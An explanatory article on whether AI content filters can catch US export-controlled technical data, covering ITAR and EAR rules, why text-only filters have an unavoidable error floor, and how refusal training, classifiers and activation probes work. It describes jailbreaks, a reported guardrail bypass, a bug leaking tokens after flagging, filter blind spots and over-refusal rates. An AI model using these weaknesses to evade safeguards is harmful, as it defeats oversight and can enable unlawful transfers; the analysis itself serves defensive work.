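# Can AI content filters detect export-controlled technical data?

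## Export-controlled information and AI content filters

Export-controlled information is technical knowledge that people need their government's permission to share with certain foreigners. It includes drawings, production methods and repair instructions for weapons and for many civilian products with military uses. AI content filters are programs that check what a user asks an AI model, or what the model writes back, and block exchanges that the developer prohibits. They became relevant to export control once language models could write such technical text on request. Whether a filter can detect this text depends on the law as well as the software, because under US rules the need for a licence can depend on facts that don't appear in the text, such as the reader's citizenship.

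### Why governments control information as well as goods

A country that learns how to make jet engines gains more than one that buys an engine, because it can keep making and improving them. The best-known American statement of this reasoning is the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written by a Pentagon advisory task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and concluded that in all four industries design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than finished products. It found that selling a product does not usually pass on the current methods behind it. It also stressed that know-how cannot be taken back once released, and that the recipient can build further advances on it.

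The task force ranked transfers by how actively the supplier taught the recipient, with design information accompanied by extensive teaching at the top. By that measure, a chatbot that answers correctly could be an effective channel, because it can explain a design, correct a user's attempt and answer follow-up questions. The task force also thought that hard-won know-how was unlikely to leak by accident. That assumption is weaker for a public AI model, which may reveal know-how that no employee of the developer decided to release.

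Congress wrote the same concern into current law. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018) directs the president to prohibit unauthorised technology transfers to foreign persons, whether they are inside or outside the United States. But Congress also provided that the government should use export controls only as far as necessary, and it recognised that one country's controls generally work less well on items widely available abroad. Blocking too much therefore conflicts with the policy's aims, as well as annoying users.

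### The two sets of rules and their lists

Most American controls on technical information come from two sets of regulations. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern military items and information about them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover certain military items and "dual-use" items, meaning civilian items with possible military uses (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The EAR do not apply to items that the State Department exclusively controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*). Other agencies administer sanctions and controls on nuclear technology.

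The ITAR are based on the US Munitions List, which has 21 categories, starting with firearms, artillery and ammunition and continuing with missiles and bombs. In the July 2026 text of eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), each of the first three categories has a paragraph adding the "technical data" directly related to its hardware. eCFR's *Technical data* defines the term mainly as information required to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defence article, which is roughly an item on the list. This includes blueprints, photographs and plain written instructions. The definition excludes general engineering principles that universities commonly teach and basic descriptions of what a weapon is for.

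The list also changes. *Recent ITAR Amendments Expand the U.S. Munitions List and Signal Further Expansion* (Stagg, 2025) describes amendments to 15 of the 21 categories, so a filter built carefully from the earlier text would have needed checking against most of the new one.

The EAR's list, the Commerce Control List, has a more regular layout. An archived page titled *Commerce Control List* shows ten categories, including electronics, computers, and aerospace and propulsion. Each is divided into the same five groups: equipment, testing and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Classify your item*, every entry has a five-character code made up of a digit for the category, a letter for the group, and three digits for the particular entry. A code that begins with 3E therefore marks electronics technology, meaning know-how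 rather than a chip or a machine. If the EAR cover an item but no entry describes it, the item is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence, although a prohibited recipient or use can change that.

In the EAR, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item that the rules cover. *Controlled information* here means either technical data under the ITAR or technology that needs a licence under the EAR. The *export status* of a piece of information is whether giving it to a particular recipient needs government authorisation.

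Both regimes exclude information that is already public, termed "public domain" in the ITAR and "published" in the EAR. The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research, the content of university catalogue courses and information in published patents. These exclusions matter for AI because developers train models largely on public text.

### Exports that never leave the country

Information can be exported without crossing a border. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*. The release can be a conversation, or a look at equipment that reveals how it works. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. The ITAR regulate the same kind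 of release, but Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* notes that they do not use the term in quite the same way.

The EAR and the ITAR differ on which countries count as the destination when someone shares controlled information with a foreign national. Suppose a chemist was once a citizen of Norway, later became a citizen of Brazil, and now works in Ohio on a temporary visa. If a colleague tells her something that the EAR control, the colleague has made an export to Brazil, her most recent country of citizenship. If the ITAR control it, the export is to both Norway and Brazil, because the ITAR rule, which CustomsMobile reprints, covers every country where a person holds or has ever held citizenship. Saying the same sentence to an American in the same office would not be an export. A filter that reads only the sentence cannot tell these cases apart.

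US law is the main case here because most of the published work is American, but other states have similar regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, its shared standards control technology only if it is required for a listed item to reach the performance or function that is the reason it is listed. Basic research and public-domain information are generally exempt. "Catch-all" controls can also cover unlisted software and technology bound for uses such as a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. Britain has its own Strategic Export Control List. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, 2025) describes export compliance at research institutions as labour-intensive and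 often dependent on an expert's reading of the law.

Enforcement is difficult everywhere because authorities see far less of a transfer by email or download than of a crate at a port. SIPRI notes that they have to rely on methods such as specialised audits and digital forensics.

### Models, access and replies

Export controls can apply to an AI model, its use, or what it writes. Public debate has mostly been about the model and its use. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended controls to model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export of its Mythos and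 Fable models, including to foreign persons on its own staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The department began to loosen the order two weeks later.

Content filters address the narrower problem of whether a particular reply contains controlled information and whether the user may have it. A developer could hold every licence it needs for the model itself and still face this problem with each message.

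Developers usually guard a deployed model in two ways. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline certain requests. A *content filter* is a separate classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It reads the request, the reply or both, and can block or reroute the exchange. Masnick (2026) recounts in *export controls* that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with extra guardrails for requests that looked ill-intentioned.

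There are names for the ways such safeguards fail, and a bakery can illustrate them. Suppose the bakery's website has a chatbot, and the owner wants only staff to see the recipe for the house ginger cake.

- If the chatbot gives a customer the recipe, that is a *miss*: the filter has let prohibited content through.
- If the chatbot refuses to tell a customer whether the cake contains nuts, that is a *false alarm*: the filter has blocked permitted content.
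- If a rival baker words a request for the recipe so that the safeguards take it for something else, that is *adversarial prompting*. When it works, people call it a *jailbreak*.
- If a customer planning a party asks for help with the sums in a shopping spreadsheet, and a correct answer would reproduce the recipe's quantities, that is a *benign-context request*.

The customer with the spreadsheet may not know that the recipe is secret. A benign-context request can be a cover story or genuine, and the reply reveals the same information either way. The owner could prevent nearly every miss by having the filter block all talk of cake, but the chatbot would then be useless.

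### What a filter might not notice

In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the Law Reform Institute accepts that current safeguards may block obvious requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. It doubts that they will reliably detect export-controlled material if a user disguises the request through adversarial prompting or places it inside a harmless-looking task, such as coding help or creative writing. The institute did not test this judgement about present systems. Its own tests of AI models drew out information that would likely count as controlled, but they used only straightforward questions.

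The judgement is still plausible. A request for help building a bomb contains the word "bomb" or something close to it. Technical data includes maintenance steps, test procedures and assembly instructions, much of which reads like any other engineering text. A sentence giving an adhesive's curing temperature looks the same whether the adhesive is used in a garden chair or in an item on the Munitions List.

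But a filter can miss controlled information for two reasons, which call for different repairs. The developer may have built it to recognise a category of prohibited content, but a particular request still misleads it. For example, the bakery's filter is built to catch requests for the ginger cake recipe, but the rival baker's wording gets past it. Or the developer may never have built the filter to recognise the category. If the bakery also keeps its marzipan recipe secret, but the owner forgot to tell the programmer, the rival can get that recipe by asking for it directly.

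The events behind the Anthropic order look like a case of safeguards being bypassed. According to public reporting relayed by Mayer Brown, researchers had found a way around the model's guardrails to restricted cybersecurity abilities. The developer had already identified this category as dangerous.

The Law Reform Institute's results point more towards a missing filter category than towards disguised requests, since plain questions drew export-controlled information. The results don't settle the matter, because a filter that covers a subject can also misjudge a plain question, and the two errors look the same from outside. A developer might also have allowed the reply on purpose, believing the information was public. The institute leaves open whether developers' safeguards take export classifications into account.

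If disguised requests get past a filter, developers can use familiar fixes, such as training it on more of those requests or having it read the model's replies as well as the user's messages. These fixes don't help if the filter has no category for export-controlled information. Someone would first have to define that category from two long lists that officials keep amending, taking into account exemptions for public information and rules that give different results for different readers. Without that category, a filter that blocks every known jailbreak could still let controlled information through to people who simply ask for it.

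Either problem can arise when a request has a benign context. The party spreadsheet might hide the ginger cake from a filter the programmer built to catch it. It might also contain the marzipan, which that filter would have let through even without the spreadsheet.

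## How the export status of a text is decided

A company lawyer who has to classify a page of engineering notes starts with the thing the notes describe. Neither the ITAR nor the EAR has a list of forbidden sentences. Both mainly list items, and a piece of information gets its status from its connection to one of them. The full determination comes down to six questions:

1. Is the item on the Munitions List, or specially designed for something on it?
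2. If so, is the information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify it?
3. If the ITAR don't cover the information, does an entry on the Commerce Control List?
4. Is the information already public, or free for a related reason?
5. Who will receive it, and where?
6. Does a licence exception, or the use the recipient has in mind, change the answer?

Someone who knows the field can often partly answer the first three questions from the notes alone. The answers to the rest depend mostly on information that isn't in the notes.

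### From the item to the information

Some entries on the Munitions List name a weapon. Others extend to anything "specially designed" for a listed purpose. eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed* first defines the term broadly, to cover any part, accessory or software for use in or with a defence article. It then excludes some of these items, including screws, washers and springs of any shape, and parts whose function, performance and fit match those of a part already in production for an unlisted product.

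Two more releases depend on what the developers knew or intended. A part falls outside the definition if they knew it would serve both listed and unlisted products, or if they developed it for general use with no particular product in mind. Both releases require documents from the time, such as contracts or marketing plans, to establish this. A part could therefore remain under the ITAR because its records were discarded, and no description of the part would show that.

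If the item is a defence article, the lawyer then examines the information. eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* does not define "required", so lawyers can argue about how closely the information must relate to the weapon. A paragraph on why steel hardens when it cools quickly describes a general engineering principle and is not controlled. Adding the settings for one particular listed part would probably make it controlled. The section also covers classified information about defence articles and anything under a government invention secrecy order.

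The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "required" technology more narrowly, as only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. In a hypothetical example from BIS, product X is on the control list if it operates at 400 MHz or above. A factory can get the product to 399 MHz at most with techniques A, B and C, but can pass 400 MHz if it also uses D and E. Only D and E are "required" technology, although the factory uses all five techniques.

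A filter that flagged every page about making product X would wrongly flag A, B and C. A filter that looked for "400 MHz" might miss a page on D that never mentions that figure. The page might not mention product X either, because under BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes* a technique like D stays controlled even when someone applies it to a product below the threshold, so an engineer with an honest question about a 300 MHz model could be asking for controlled information.

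BIS's *Scope of the General Technology Note in the Export Administration Regulations* (2014), a letter answering an enquiry, confirms that the same test applies to every technology entry on the list, including entries that never use the word "required". The test is less useful to a filter designer when an entry gives no performance level. The entry for certain military aircraft, for example, says only that they are for military use. BIS says that any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use then meets the test, "regardless of significance", so a trivial detail may need a licence even where an important general technique doesn't.

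A mention of a weapon doesn't settle which department is in charge. The Commerce list covers some components used in Munitions List aircraft, and Commerce also controls the know-how for making them. The entries also differ in the activities they cover. An entry that names only operation and repair doesn't cover information about installation.

### Information that is already public

Information that meets all these tests is still exempt from control if it is already public, but the two regimes define this differently. The ITAR's definition of "public domain", reprinted in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, lists the channels that qualify. They include bookshops, open subscriptions, public libraries, patents and unlimited distribution at open conferences in the United States. Public release in any other form also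 qualifies, but only with approval from the responsible government agency.

The EAR define "published" more loosely. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is not subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website. The EAR still cover some published encryption software, as well as firearm files on the internet that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer.

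Lawyers and compliance offices disagree on whether posting technical data on an open website puts it in the public domain under the ITAR. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes websites without access controls. The Law Reform Institute's article in Just Security takes a narrower view, under which information can be free of EAR controls but still controlled under the ITAR. The wording of the ITAR favours the narrower view. Its list of public domain sources doesn't mention websites, and the approval requirement would have little purpose if anyone could remove technical data from control by uploading it.

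The export status of research results can change even if the text stays the same. Under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, results are outside the EAR while the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. The results become subject to the EAR if the researchers' employer decides to keep them proprietary, and are outside it again if the employer later lifts that restriction.

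### The reader, the licence and the purpose

The next factor is the recipient's nationality and permanent residence. The EAR and the ITAR count nationality differently, as in the example of the chemist from Norway and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on deemed exports uses a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the chemist had since become a permanent resident of Canada, releasing EAR technology to her in Ohio would be an export to Canada.

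Sending controlled technology to a foreign recipient doesn't always require a licence. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that some biological technology can be sent without one to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. The ITAR are stricter. They require authorisation for nearly every foreign recipient of technical data, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents.

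Licence exceptions can depend on facts even further removed from the text a filter examines. One exception in BIS's notes covers the minimum information needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a product exported under a licence. The owner of a lawfully exported machine may therefore be able to receive a repair instruction freely when the owner of an identical smuggled machine can't.

"Catch-all" controls can also restrict unlisted technology if the recipient intends to use it in nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons projects. The American version applies if the exporter knows of such a use, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and an exporter who avoids finding out is not protected by doing so. BIS can also notify a company that a particular transaction needs a licence, which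 changes the document's status on the day the notice arrives.

CSET notes that separate rules forbid Americans to support weapons projects of these kinds even if everything they use is published or open source, because the rules control the help and not the information. A filter has some chance of detecting a user's purpose from the conversation, for example if the user mentions a missile programme, but few people state their immigration status when they ask about a valve.

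### How long a ruling takes

Under eCFR's *§ 120.4 Commodity jurisdiction*, an exporter who can't tell whether the Munitions List covers an item can ask the State Department to decide by filing a *commodity jurisdiction request*. The State Department consults the Defense and Commerce departments. According to eCFR's *§ 120.12 Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, officials consider the item's form, fit, function and performance, and the applicant's account of the history of its design and use.

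The department has to give a preliminary response within ten working days of a complete request. If it has given no final answer after 45 days, the applicant can ask for faster processing. A first-level appeal can add another 30 days. Around 300 applicants a year use the form, and each spends about four hours filling it in, according to PolicyRisk's *Is Your Product Export-Ready?* (2026). The ruling only identifies which department they should apply to for permission to export, as BIS's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request* explains.

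Getting the licence itself takes longer. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in 2025. State Department licences took roughly 43 days on average, according to an official's comparison in Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. But only about 31 companies gave substantive answers, and firms with delayed applications had the most reason to reply, so the official average is the better guide to the usual case.

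Many exporters classify their own products without filing a request. The Just Security article estimates that even then, an expert typically needs hours to compare the technical details with the regulations. A developer could send a few hard examples to an expert or the State Department and learn from the answers, but couldn't do that for each message, because a chatbot finishes its reply in seconds.

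### When a model writes the text

The public-information exclusions are easiest to apply when a reply repeats a published passage. If a model reproduces a paragraph from an open journal, the information is already published, and the EAR don't cover it. A filter would still have to find the journal or have other evidence that it exists. The model may also change a detail, such as a temperature, and then the user has received information that the journal doesn't contain.

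The export status of a reply is harder to decide when the reply draws on several sources. The Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security that a model can combine scattered public facts into structured guidance, or go beyond them, and so create controlled information that no single source contained. Bloomfield and two colleagues make the same argument about biology, more cautiously. Two of the three work at the institute, so their argument isn't independent support.

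The argument is strong when the model goes beyond its sources, for example by producing a correct new design value that nobody has published. It is weaker when the model only organises known facts. Suppose five journals have each described one of the techniques for making product X, and a model explains all five in a single reply. Only the advice to use them together is new, and a good engineer might have worked that out from the same journals. But if nobody had realised that techniques D and E belong together, that advice could be what gets the factory past 400 MHz. Neither exclusion mentions compilations, so an expert would have to judge how much the combination adds.

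The institute thinks a model's reply is not itself a publication. Both exclusions require that the information be available to the public at large, and a model writes a reply for one person.

There is a serious counterargument that whatever any customer could get by typing a question into a public chatbot is already available to the public. The EAR's list of channels begins with the words "such as", so it isn't complete, and it includes subscriptions open to anybody who wants one. A public chatbot is very nearly such a subscription, since anyone can sign up and ask the same question, and the user can usually pass on the answer. On this view, a reply shown to one user can still be published, just as a library book is still published when one person reads it alone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* partly supports this view. It says the "published" rule could plausibly exempt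 Anthropic's Fable model from export controls as widely disseminated software, and it connects the rule to First Amendment values of free access to information. That argument is about the model, though, and extending it to each reply is a further step.

The library comparison is flawed because, unlike a book, an AI reply doesn't exist until someone asks for it. The EAR exempt technology that someone "has" made available, and a reply can't have been made available before it exists. BIS reasoned similarly in a 2016 rule, recounted in the Harvard Law Review essay, that potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal anything. If an unwritten reply has not been released to one person, it is hard to see how it could have been released to everyone. The argument that unwritten replies are already public is even weaker under the ITAR because of their fixed channels and approval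 requirement.

So the institute probably has the stronger argument about newly composed technical text, and the exclusions probably do cover text that closely repeats published material. Neither department had issued authoritative guidance when the institute wrote. If the first user to receive a newly composed reply posts it on an open forum, the EAR may treat the same words as published by the time a second user receives them.

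### One paragraph under five sets of facts

A paragraph about assembling an invented part, the dorrin valve, might read, "Fit the collar, turn it until the two marks meet, and lock it. Check the marks again after an hour."

In the civil cases below, a company developed the valve for a greenhouse heater. An invented entry on the Commerce Control List covers the know-how for assembling it and requires a licence for Russia but not for Canada. In the military cases, the company developed the valve solely for a torpedo, the valve meets the definition of "specially designed", and no exemption for Canada applies. In all the cases, the paragraph counts as "required", each reader is a citizen of one country and lives there, and no sanctions rule or weapons project affects the outcome.

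| Case | Valve | Where the paragraph has appeared | Reader | Export status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civil | Nowhere public | Canadian | No licence needed |
| 2 | Civil | Nowhere public | Russian | Commerce licence needed |
| 3 | Civil | Open website | Russian | Outside the EAR, so no licence needed |
| 4 | Military | Nowhere public | Canadian | State Department authorisation needed |
| 5 | Military | Open website, without government approval | Russian | Disputed: authorisation needed unless the website counts as public domain |

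The same paragraph can require a licence in one case and not in another. If it describes the heater valve, sharing it with a Russian reader instead of a Canadian one requires a licence, but publishing it on an open website removes that requirement. If the valve belongs to a torpedo, sharing the paragraph with the Canadian requires authorisation too, and publishing it online may not be enough to remove that requirement for anyone abroad. The reader's purpose could also change the result. If the Canadian in the first case wanted the heater for a chemical weapons plant, and the company knew it, the catch-all rules would require a licence.

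The words "greenhouse" and "torpedo" don't appear in the paragraph either. A longer conversation might well include one of them, and a good filter would use it. But a user can leave the word out, or may be working from a drawing that shows only the valve.

### The errors that a text-only filter can't avoid

Safety filters usually score an exchange for harm by its content. That makes sense for a subject like nerve agents, where the developer may want to refuse everyone. But as the valve example shows, identical texts can differ in export status. Better training therefore can't eliminate the errors of a filter that reads only the text.

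Suppose the same text comes up 1,000 times, and the law requires authorisation in 300 of them. A filter that reads only the text can't tell those 300 occasions from the rest. It makes 300 misses if it always lets the text through, and 700 false alarms if it always blocks it. Blocking at random can't bring the total below 300 errors on average. A coin toss, for example, would average 150 misses and 350 false alarms, or 500 errors.

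Let *p* be the share of occasions on which the text is controlled. Always letting it through gives an error rate of *p*, and always blocking it gives 1 − *p*. A filter that randomly blocks it a fraction *q* of the time makes misses at a rate of (1 − *q*)*p* and false alarms at a rate of *q*(1 − *p*), for a total of *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). This total changes linearly with *q*, so it is lowest at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1. The error rate is therefore at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, or min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

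If the five cases of the dorrin valve were equally common, authorisation would be necessary in two of them, or in three if the website doesn't count as public domain. A text-only filter would give the same answer in all five cases, so it would be wrong at least 40% of the time either way. A court ruling on whether websites count as public domain would not lower that minimum.

The floor is highest at *p* = 0.5, where a filter can do no better than a coin toss. It is low when nearly every appearance of a text has the same status. A formula from a school textbook has a *p* close to 0, so a filter that always lets it through is rarely wrong. If 980 of 1,000 requests for an unpublished torpedo manual come from people who would need authorisation, a filter that always blocks it is wrong 20 times.

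A low floor can be misleading, though. If 980 of the 1,000 people asking a service for that manual are Americans at home and the other 20 are foreigners who need authorisation, the rule with the fewest errors is to give the manual to everybody. That rule is right 98% of the time but catches no unauthorised exports. A developer who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm would do better to block all 1,000 requests, since the 20 misses would be as bad as 2,000 false alarms and blocking causes only 980. That choice may be sensible, but the filter then refuses 49 permitted readers for each one it should refuse.

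Averages over many texts can hide the problem in the same way. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 exchanges are about school physics and are never controlled, and the other 100 all contain the same paragraph, which is controlled in 40 of them. The best possible text-only filter would make 40 errors, all on that paragraph. The developer could report 96% accuracy, even though accuracy would be only 60% on the one paragraph whose export status was in doubt.

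These are the minimum errors for a filter that reads every text correctly. A real filter may also misjudge whether a technique is "required" or fail to recognise the item, which would add more errors. A developer can lower the minimum only by giving the filter more facts. If the filter knew the reader's nationality, it could separate the first two cases of the valve perfectly. But the nationality would have to be true, and the Just Security article points out that users can falsify their location and hide who they are.

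## How refusal training and content filters decide

A pharmacology student asks a chatbot how a substance in snake venom lowers blood pressure, and how chemists changed it to make a pill. The question is innocent, and research of this kind led to the drug captopril. But the question involves toxins and molecular design, which Anthropic, for one, still guards closely. Several safeguards may act on it before the student gets an answer, and another may act weeks later. Developers built these safeguards mainly to prevent biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but a filter for export-controlled information would probably use the same components.

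### From the question to the log

The model that writes the answer has usually had refusal training, so it may decline without a separate filter. It works from the whole conversation, including the student's earlier messages. Developers used to train models mainly to judge whether a request was acceptable, and then either comply or refuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, moved to "safe-completions", which focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on what the user intends. For example, the model might explain how the venom affects blood vessels but leave out laboratory steps that would help a poisoner. Judging the answer suits export control better than judging intent, because an honest engineer's question can still call for controlled information.

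OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for the model without its surrounding filters. On biology requests that OpenAI classed as severe, Astra scored 99.8% for safety, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released two months earlier. Astra also refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1%. In tests of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). About one in twelve of these requests still got past Astra, which is a good reason to add filters that don't rely on the model to refuse.

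A classifier that screens the request can stop an exchange before the model has written anything. It can also catch a user who tries to set up a code for the reply. But it has to predict what the reply will contain, and the student's question could lead to a textbook paragraph or to a laboratory protocol.

A classifier on the reply scores the text as the model produces it, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it doesn't have to predict what the model will write. If the score gets too high, the system cuts the reply off, but the user may already have read part of it. The software around the classifier can also fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version, a software error let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

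OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier system. A fast classifier first decides whether a message is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety policy identifies which kind of threat, if any, the reply falls under and blocks high-risk replies. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of the prohibited biology content and 80.6% of the prohibited cyber content. The student's question would reach the slower model. A question about assembling a torpedo valve probably wouldn't, because it is about neither subject.

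Systems also differ in what they do after a classifier fires. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the requests that the classifiers caught, and told users whenever this happened. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such *fallback*. A fallback annoys the student less than a refusal would. It makes sense if the danger comes from abilities that only the strongest model has, but export law doesn't exempt weaker models. If Opus 4.8 can also explain how to assemble the torpedo valve, the fallback doesn't keep that information from the user.

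A developer can also limit a model's responses without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software blogger, quotes Anthropic's plan to do this with Fable 5 by making it less effective on certain work that could help develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A developer could treat controlled information the same way, but users who don't know that a filter has fired can't report a false alarm.

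The last safeguard is a review of the logs, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation contains. The factory in the earlier example needed techniques A to E to make product X. A user could ask about one technique a week, and each conversation might look harmless. OpenAI escalates accounts that reach set risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, and can then restrict or ban them. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It has since softened this policy for businesses. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that stores the data in cloud space the customer controls.

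Log review comes too late to stop the reply it examines. This matters more for export violations than for harms that require many replies, because a single reply may complete an export violation. These safeguards also can't establish a user's citizenship. After the June export order, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

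### Reading the model's activations

Running a second language model over every message takes a lot of computation. A *probe* is a classifier that needs much less because it uses the first model's *activations*, the numbers that model already computes internally as it processes text. The only added computation is the probe's own small calculation.

In the simplest version, the probe multiplies the activations at token *t*, written *h*ₜ, by a set of learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*:

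*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, about 21,000 times as many.

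Training a probe to judge unfinished replies takes some care when the labels cover whole exchanges. Two replies might open with the same harmless paragraph on blood pressure, and only one of them go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training then pushes the score of the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token in proportion to *e*ᶻ, so that a token with *z* = 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with *z* = −4. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, and it learns mostly from the tokens where harm seems to appear. They also averaged *z* over 16 tokens at a time during training, to keep one odd word from stopping a reply.

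Long documents cause a different problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyber misuse in users' requests. Probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones. A probe that averages over a whole document can miss a short passage. For example, if 10 tokens score 5 and the other 9,990 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless document. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average helped. A filter for controlled information would need something similar, since a manual of several hundred pages may contain only one restricted procedure.

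Google's team also combined a probe with a language model. The system allows requests that the probe scores below a lower cut-off, blocks those it scores above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Using the language model on about 8% of requests gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

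A probe may do better than a model that reads the text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested one at the AI company Reflection AI. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe slowed the system by only 0.6% in one test, with an extra processor to run it. It had an advantage, though, because its developers trained it on over a million passages labelled under their own cyber policy. They also set the cut-off so that it flagged up to 5% of harmless sessions in a difficult test set. A false-alarm rate near that on ordinary traffic would make a public chatbot very irritating to use.

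Probes still have the same limit as text-only filters. If nothing in the conversation or the model's knowledge distinguishes a heater valve from a torpedo valve, the model's activations won't distinguish them either.

### Turning a written policy into a classifier

The paper on Anthropic's 2025 *Constitutional Classifiers* is still the clearest public account of how a developer turns a policy into a working filter, though the classifiers it describes are now a generation old. The policy is a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and allow. For the bakery's chatbot, it might list the ginger cake's quantities and mixing order as blocked, and allergens, prices and the history of gingerbread as allowed.

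Sharma and colleagues then proceeded as follows:

1. They had a language model without refusal training write requests covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. They multiplied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by rewriting them as known types of jailbreak.
3. They had a model invent further attacks, and added a large stock of ordinary harmless text.
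4. They trained one language model on all this to classify requests, and another to classify replies.

To cover a new subject, the developer edits the constitution and runs the process again. This flexibility is the best reason to think the method could extend to export control. But the classifier won't cover a subject that the constitution leaves out. The researchers also found that the allowed list was essential for limiting false alarms.

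Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company invited 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, one method of prompting that would work on nearly every prohibited question in the field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 people actively took part, and by a cautious estimate they spent over 3,000 hours searching. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

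The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. The researchers then built a more practical version to guard against chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks it had not been trained on, this version blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model's refusal training alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

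The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% describe different classifiers, though people often quote them together. The attackers spent the 3,000 hours on the prototype, while the 0.38% is the refusal rate of the practical version, which they never attacked. That rate comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 refusals. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The two constitutions differed in more than breadth, but the comparison suggests that a filter covering 21 categories of munitions and ten of dual-use goods could also have a higher refusal rate.

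### The 2026 successor

The 2025 design used one classifier for requests and another for replies, and the reply classifier had no access to the request. Attackers could exploit this because some replies look harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the reply together with the request. It was harder to bypass but took 50% more compute to run.

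A later version reduces computation by screening every exchange with a small classifier and passing only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, a probe screens the exchanges and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The decision to block is based on a weighted average of the probe's and the larger classifier's scores. The table gives the results for the four systems.

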